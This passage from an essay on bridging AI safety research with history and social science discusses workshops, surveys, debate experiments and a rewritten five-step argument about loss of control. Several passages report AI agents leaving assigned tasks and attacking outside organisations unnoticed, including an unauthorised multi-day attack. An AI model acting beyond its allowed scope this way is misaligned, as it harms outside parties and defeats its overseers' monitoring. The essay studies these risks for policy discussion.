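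Navaie applies his strictest standard to claims used to justify deploying or governing a system. He mainly has in mind claims that a system is safe. But "governments should require safeguards now" is also a claim about governing AI, so researchers who make it should meet the same standard.

### A checklist for one claim

Suppose the researcher wants to tell the panel that outside monitoring should begin before AI companies deploy more capable agents, because the companies can't be relied on to notice when their agents attack outsiders. He could prepare by filling in four rows.

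| What to state | For this claim |
|---|---|
| **Source** | Reports from the companies, from the organisations their agents attacked and from outside investigators, with a note of who paid for each |
| **Method** | For every known incident, record when the agents left their assigned task, when the company noticed, and who alerted it |
| **Who could contradict it** | Company staff who can see the logs, the organisations attacked, and a historian or sociologist with access to internal messages |
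| **What would count against it** | Over the next year, the companies' own monitoring stops most such agents before they reach an outside system |

The known incidents in the second row probably make a company's monitoring look worse than it is, because attacks that the company stops early may never become public. Aviation has schemes that protect people who report hazards, and AI companies could agree to something similar for near misses. Until they do, the researcher should claim only that companies have sometimes failed to notice attacks.

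## Holding the exchange and judging whether it worked

A researcher who has prepared a claim and its evidence still has to present them to people who may think he has asked the wrong question. Historians have rarely taken part in organised exchanges about AI safety. Most organisers have paired AI safety researchers with psychologists, with AI ethics researchers, or with computer scientists who expect slower change, so a researcher planning an exchange with historians has to learn from those cases.

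### Two kinds of invitation

The earliest prominent invitation to social scientists was narrow. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) expected developers to train AI on people's judgements, so they wanted to know when people judge well. They proposed experiments on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which gave the more true and useful information. In their example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and wins because the first has nothing to add.

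Debate works only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones. Irving and Askell thought it might help a careful judge but make a biased one worse, and whether it does is a question for psychology. The AI of 2019 couldn't argue well enough for the experiments, so people would play its part, and the social scientists would need no training in machine learning.

Irving and Askell, who then worked at OpenAI, announced that the company was hiring social scientists full time. The fields they named included experimental psychology, economics and political science, but not history or sociology. They were clear about what the job was. A sociologist might have wanted to ask who chooses the judges, but that question fell outside the job because Irving and Askell had decided to start with the values of a single person.

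In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) wrote that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They argued that the field's technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's current and potential dangers. Social scientists would then help decide what counts as a danger, a much larger role than helping to test a method, which is what Irving and Askell had wanted from them.

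Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger supported the same demand with historical examples in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, were less accurate on darker skin, so they often missed dangerously low levels during the COVID pandemic. In both cases the designers overlooked some of the people who would depend on the device, and a broader team might have noticed. The examples help less with loss of control, where nobody is yet sure what to test.

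### The Stanford workshop

Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford on 16 and 17 November 2023 between AI safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability and ethics in AI. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) summarises the talks and the objections to them. Shazeda Ahmed opened with her research on how the AI safety community maintains itself, then suggested in discussion that the fairness researchers could learn from how well that community is organised.

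Dylan Hadfield-Menell's talk at Stanford was probably the most useful for anyone trying to connect the two groups. He and Simon Zhuang had analysed a system that optimises an incomplete measure of what somebody wants. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad for that person because the system takes resources away from whatever the measure omits. In the talk, he applied the same proof to a measure that omits some of the people.

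Suppose a city has ten units of water to divide between two districts, and each district's welfare is the natural logarithm of its share. With five units each, both have a welfare of 1.6. A system that maximises only the northern district's welfare might give it 9.9 units, which raises its welfare to 2.3 and lowers the southern district's to −2.3. If the system moves another 0.09 units north, the northern district gains almost nothing, but the southern district's welfare falls to −4.6 and can keep falling without limit, even though nobody told the system to harm that district.

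A technical argument for worrying about AI therefore also supports letting more people decide what AI is for. Some in the audience doubted that the argument fits real systems, because the proof assumes that the things people care about are independent. If the north ate food grown in the south, for example, cutting off the south's water would hurt the north too. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove this kind of dependence between people and institutions.

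Two AI companies presented attempts to involve the public. Researchers at Google DeepMind held focus groups with people from four communities marginalised in the United States, and used the discussions to write rules for a model. Anthropic and a partner organisation asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on them. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's rules, and showed slightly less bias. Participants asked whether a private company should run such a process at all, and whether keeping only the rules with broad support would favour majorities.

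Most of the exchange concerned whose preferences a model should follow, and little concerned whether people could lose control of one. Valenzuela and Harding record plenty of disagreement but nobody changing their mind. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* adds that Lazar and others were planning further events, so the workshop at least made them want to continue.

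### A wider definition of AI safety

Another way to bring people in is to change what "AI safety" means. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) see three drawbacks in tying the term to existential risk. Researchers with other reasons to care about safety may feel excluded, the public may think the field studies nothing else, and people who doubt that risk may resist safety measures in general.

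To find out what the field studies, they searched two large academic databases for papers that combined a term for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which closed on 1 November 2023, produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. After reading titles and abstracts, and then full texts, they kept 383. The largest of eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The few papers on existential risk belonged to the smallest group, "undesirable behavior".

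Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the work of older safety fields, such as aviation safety. Their evidence shows that a lot of engineering research fits a broad definition of AI safety, but their search terms helped produce that result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and someone who makes an image classifier robust to bad data may never have thought of the work as AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many advocates of the five steps publish.

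A historian may well find the wider field easier to support, since it resembles the safety engineering she already knows. But she can support all of it and still reject the claim that people could permanently lose influence to AI. A researcher who uses "AI safety" in the wide sense to win her agreement, and in the narrow sense when he asks for money, will lose her trust.

### What gets in the way of joint research

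In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked AI safety and ethics researchers why so few of them study people directly, through interviews, experiments or fieldwork. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative work, such as ethics, with no separate group for historians.

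The survey asked respondents how much several barriers had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. One interviewee had lost the grant for a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Some junior researchers had supervisors who opposed such work, and one of these researchers planned to "shoehorn" it into a doctorate that would look like ordinary AI research.

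Technical researchers also valued studies of people less, and both groups saw less advantage in them for future risks than for current ones. Bo and colleagues estimated how much more useful each group found these studies than alternatives such as automated benchmarks. For a serious current risk, sociotechnical researchers rated studies of people 0.74 points higher than the alternatives, and technical researchers rated them 0.42 points higher. For a serious future risk, such as human extinction, the estimates were 0.41 and 0.09. Technical researchers therefore saw almost no advantage in studying people for future risks, where the safety argument most needs scholars of institutions.

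These figures probably understate the resistance, because people who volunteer to discuss research with human subjects tend to like it, and industry researchers were under-represented. Historians would also face somewhat different barriers. Those who work in archives don't need to recruit participants, but they need a company's permission to see its records.

Roytburg and Miller recommend shared research programmes and venues to bring safety and ethics researchers together. The association's conference is one such venue. Bo and colleagues' interviewees liked the idea of it, but one said that its attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year", and another said that "the safety groups have money and presence". Organisers who want a historian to do more than give a talk should pay for her time and negotiate her access before they announce the project.

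### Why the two sides talk past each other

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think the trouble often comes from how beliefs fit together. They describe a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, methods, predictions, ways of reading evidence and possibly values that reinforce one another. Someone who takes one statement out of the bundle and reads it with their own assumptions will usually find it foolish.

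For example, the *AI 2027* team kept asking Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027. When they answered that it would look much like 2025, the team asked about 2035 or 2045, and considered their lack of a scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the future to depend heavily on political choices nobody has made yet, so they thought detailed scenarios made sense only to people who already shared the team's worldview.

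They give another example from Scott Alexander's reply on the AI Futures Project's blog. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting. Alexander answered that there had been no evolutionary pressure for people to become as good at forecasting as possible. But they had already argued that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, so he was arguing against a view they didn't hold.

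They therefore prefer moderated conversations to written rebuttals, and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. In a live conversation, people can correct a misunderstanding before they build an argument on it. If the participants can also edit the recording before publication, they are more willing to ask questions that might make them look stupid. AI Futures Project links to three debates between members of the two teams.

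This account fits the historian and the researcher on the panel well, but it could excuse anyone from answering a hard question. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point, although some of his points, such as how many doctors use AI for diagnosis, don't depend on a worldview. His reply did lead them to explain why they had said so little about recursive self-improvement, and to clarify that the limit on forecasting accuracy can move as data improve. Only the participants have judged the conversations a success, and nobody seems to have compared them with written exchanges. A sensible compromise is to talk first and then write something that both sides can correct.

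### What the two teams agreed

The two teams did this in 2025. In July, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote a first draft describing where they agreed, and members of both teams revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

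Asterisk, a magazine, published the result on 12 November. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, use "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that:

1. until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology
2. strong AGI would not be a normal technology if people developed and deployed it in the near future
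3. AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks
4. AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet
6. nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned
7. current AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons
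8. developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test their models, and whistleblowers need better protection
9. governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing
10. the spread of AI through the economy is generally good
11. rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it

They also listed their remaining disagreements. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can manage AI with controls that don't depend on alignment, while the others expect those controls to fail as AI becomes more capable than people.

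Agreement on the second point means little, because a system that can do virtually everything a person can would, almost by definition, not be normal. The first point now looks weaker in one respect. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that AI before strong AGI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents pursued an unauthorised attack for up to three days.

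The points about policy are more useful. The two teams disagree about whether AI research will speed itself up (step 2), yet both want audits, disclosure and caution about misaligned systems (step 5). So a researcher can ask a historian to support these safeguards without persuading her of his forecast. But everyone who signed works on AI, so he shouldn't assume that she will agree, and she might object to the tenth point in particular.

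### How exchanges fail

Meetings between AI safety researchers and scholars of technology could fail in several ways that a participant can learn to recognise. Sometimes an organiser has already settled the agenda and wants a historian to make the programme look broad. She can find out by asking what would change if she objected to the agenda. If the question, the budget and the recommendations would all stay the same, the organiser wants an endorsement. Bo and colleagues use "human-washing" for the related practice of adding human participants to a study to make it look valid without designing it properly.

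A researcher may also adopt the historian's vocabulary without changing his claim. He might replace "fast takeoff" with "rapid sociotechnical transition" but give the same date, cite the same evidence and ask for the same law. Comparing the old and new predictions will reveal this. Some changes of wording do improve a claim. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, point out that "near-term" poorly describes harms such as discrimination, which will last for the foreseeable future, and that "long-term" poorly describes failures of control that may do serious harm within a decade. Naming the harm and the date instead gives the audience a claim they can check.

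A more agreeable researcher may concede every point, accepting that AI is ordinary, that the forecasts are worthless and that his field is a sect, until he can no longer say what he wants anyone to do. He should decide beforehand which concessions would require him to give up a step of the argument. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics want AI safety advocates to admit that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. He can admit this without giving up any of the five steps.

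Either side may treat disagreement as ignorance. The researcher then answers every objection by explaining again how language models work, while the historian keeps explaining who funds the researcher. Each should be able to name something the other knows that they don't, and if neither can, they have been lecturing each other.

The speakers may also ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, call one version of this "compartmentalized coexistence", in which two groups share a venue but never discuss what divides them. An organiser can check for this by asking whether either talk would have been different without the other speaker.

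Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort 3,536 papers on AI safety and AI ethics by how they treat the other field. They classed 72 as coexistence, 32 as "radical confrontation", which tries to discredit the other side, and 59 as "critical bridging", which combines collaboration with open disagreement. The remaining 95.4% were disengaged, meaning they never mentioned the other field. Most technical papers have no reason to mention it, so this figure is less bad than it sounds. The 59 critical bridging papers are more encouraging because they show that people can do this kind of work, although few have done it.

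### Judging success without counting converts

Agreement is a poor measure of success because people agree out of politeness or fatigue. Agreement can also do harm, since outsiders lose an independent opinion if the historian adopts the researcher's view after a friendly weekend.

A better test is whether the researcher and the historian can each state the other's view to the other's satisfaction. The researcher writes a paragraph that begins "She thinks" and revises it with the historian's corrections until she accepts it. Then they swap roles. A polite historian might accept a sloppy version, so it helps to show the paragraph to one of her colleagues who wasn't there.

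They should also be able to say exactly where they disagree. Suppose he thinks there is a 90% chance that AI agents will regularly act outside their instructions in the next ten years and, if they do, a 40% chance that people will lose influence they can never recover. Her figures are 80% and 2%. He therefore puts the chance of both at 36% and she puts it at 1.6%, so his estimate is 22.5 times hers. Their first figures differ by a factor of only 1.1 and their second by a factor of 20, so they should talk about whether people could recover their influence rather than about how agents will behave. A historian who distrusts such numbers can get the same benefit by saying which step she finds least believable.

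The most ambitious result would be a joint study that both expect to learn from. Bristow and colleagues recommend adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together. For the disagreement above, the pair could find a dozen public offices that use AI to sort applications and ask each to work without it for one week a year. They would record how long the work took and which tasks nobody remembered how to do. The historian would know of earlier organisations that lost a system they depended on, and could say what to look for.

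Each would first write down a prediction. His case for irreversible dependence would be weaker if the offices coped as well in the fifth year as in the first, and her case for recovery would be weaker if they could no longer cope at all. The results would have limits, because a planned week is easier than an emergency and a dozen offices can't represent a society. The study would also take years and cost far more than a computational paper, so the pair would need a patient funder.

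### The argument rewritten for a historian

The researcher can now restate the five steps. Below, "contested" marks a step that still rests on a premise many informed people reject.

Step 1 was "Competition among companies and among states keeps AI capabilities rising." He could now say:

> **1 (contested).** Before the end of 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are each unlikely to stop training more capable models for longer than six months, because each expects to lose customers and investors to the others. This could change if a law bound all three, if they could verify that the others had paused, or if they were alarmed by something their own systems had done.

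The old wording sounded like a law of nature because it named no particular companies or states and nothing that could stop them. The new wording leaves out states because their rivalry would need separate evidence. The disputed premise is that rivalry between companies outweighs alarm. OpenAI's pause, which began in late September 2026, may soon test that premise.

Step 2 was "AI systems speed up AI research itself, so the rise may accelerate." The new version separates the laboratory from everywhere else:

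> **2 (contested).** AI already does part of AI research. This could shorten the time between model generations, even if most firms and public bodies change slowly.

A historian who knows how long factories took to electrify can accept the last clause, but then she can't use slow adoption to answer the first part. She may still doubt that the gains will overcome the limits on chips, experiments and planning permission, and nobody has settled that question. If she rejects the step, the researcher should move on, because the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

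Step 3 was "Systems come to act with autonomy on goals that their developers cannot fully specify or check." He should replace the language of goals with a record of events:

> **3.** AI agents have already worked over many steps toward results that nobody asked for, and their developers did not notice in time. Developers can't yet rule this out for their next models.

This wording doesn't depend on whether a model wants anything, and it lets a sociologist blame the company's arrangements. Kapoor and colleagues agreed with something close to its second sentence, that AI will remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that tests don't detect. Critics can dispute how often it will happen outside tests, but the step gives no figure for that.

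Step 4 was "Such systems could gain influence that people cannot afterwards take back." It needs the most change, because it never said what people would lose:

> **4 (contested).** A company or government that hands work to AI may lose the staff, the skills and the outside pressure that would let people take the work back. If this happened in enough institutions at once, people might be unable to reverse it.

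The new version gives a mechanism that historians can compare with earlier cases. It is still the weakest step, because people regained control after every known incident and past societies have often recovered rights they had lost. It also describes only gradual loss of control. A researcher who fears that an AI system will seize control suddenly should say so and defend that claim separately, rather than offer the gradual version because it sounds more respectable.

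Step 5 was "Safeguards must therefore exist before the systems do." Historians know that societies have usually regulated technologies after the damage, so they will want to know which safeguards he means and what they must precede:

> **5.** Before a company or public agency gives AI agents work that it would struggle to take back, it should have outside monitoring, a tested way to cut off the agents' access, and people who can still do the work.

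The old wording depended entirely on irreversibility. In the new one, he asks for less, and step 3 is enough to justify the monitoring and the cut-off, since agents that do unrequested damage are worth stopping even if people can repair the damage. If he wants a halt to training or an international ban on more capable systems, he still has to persuade her of step 4.
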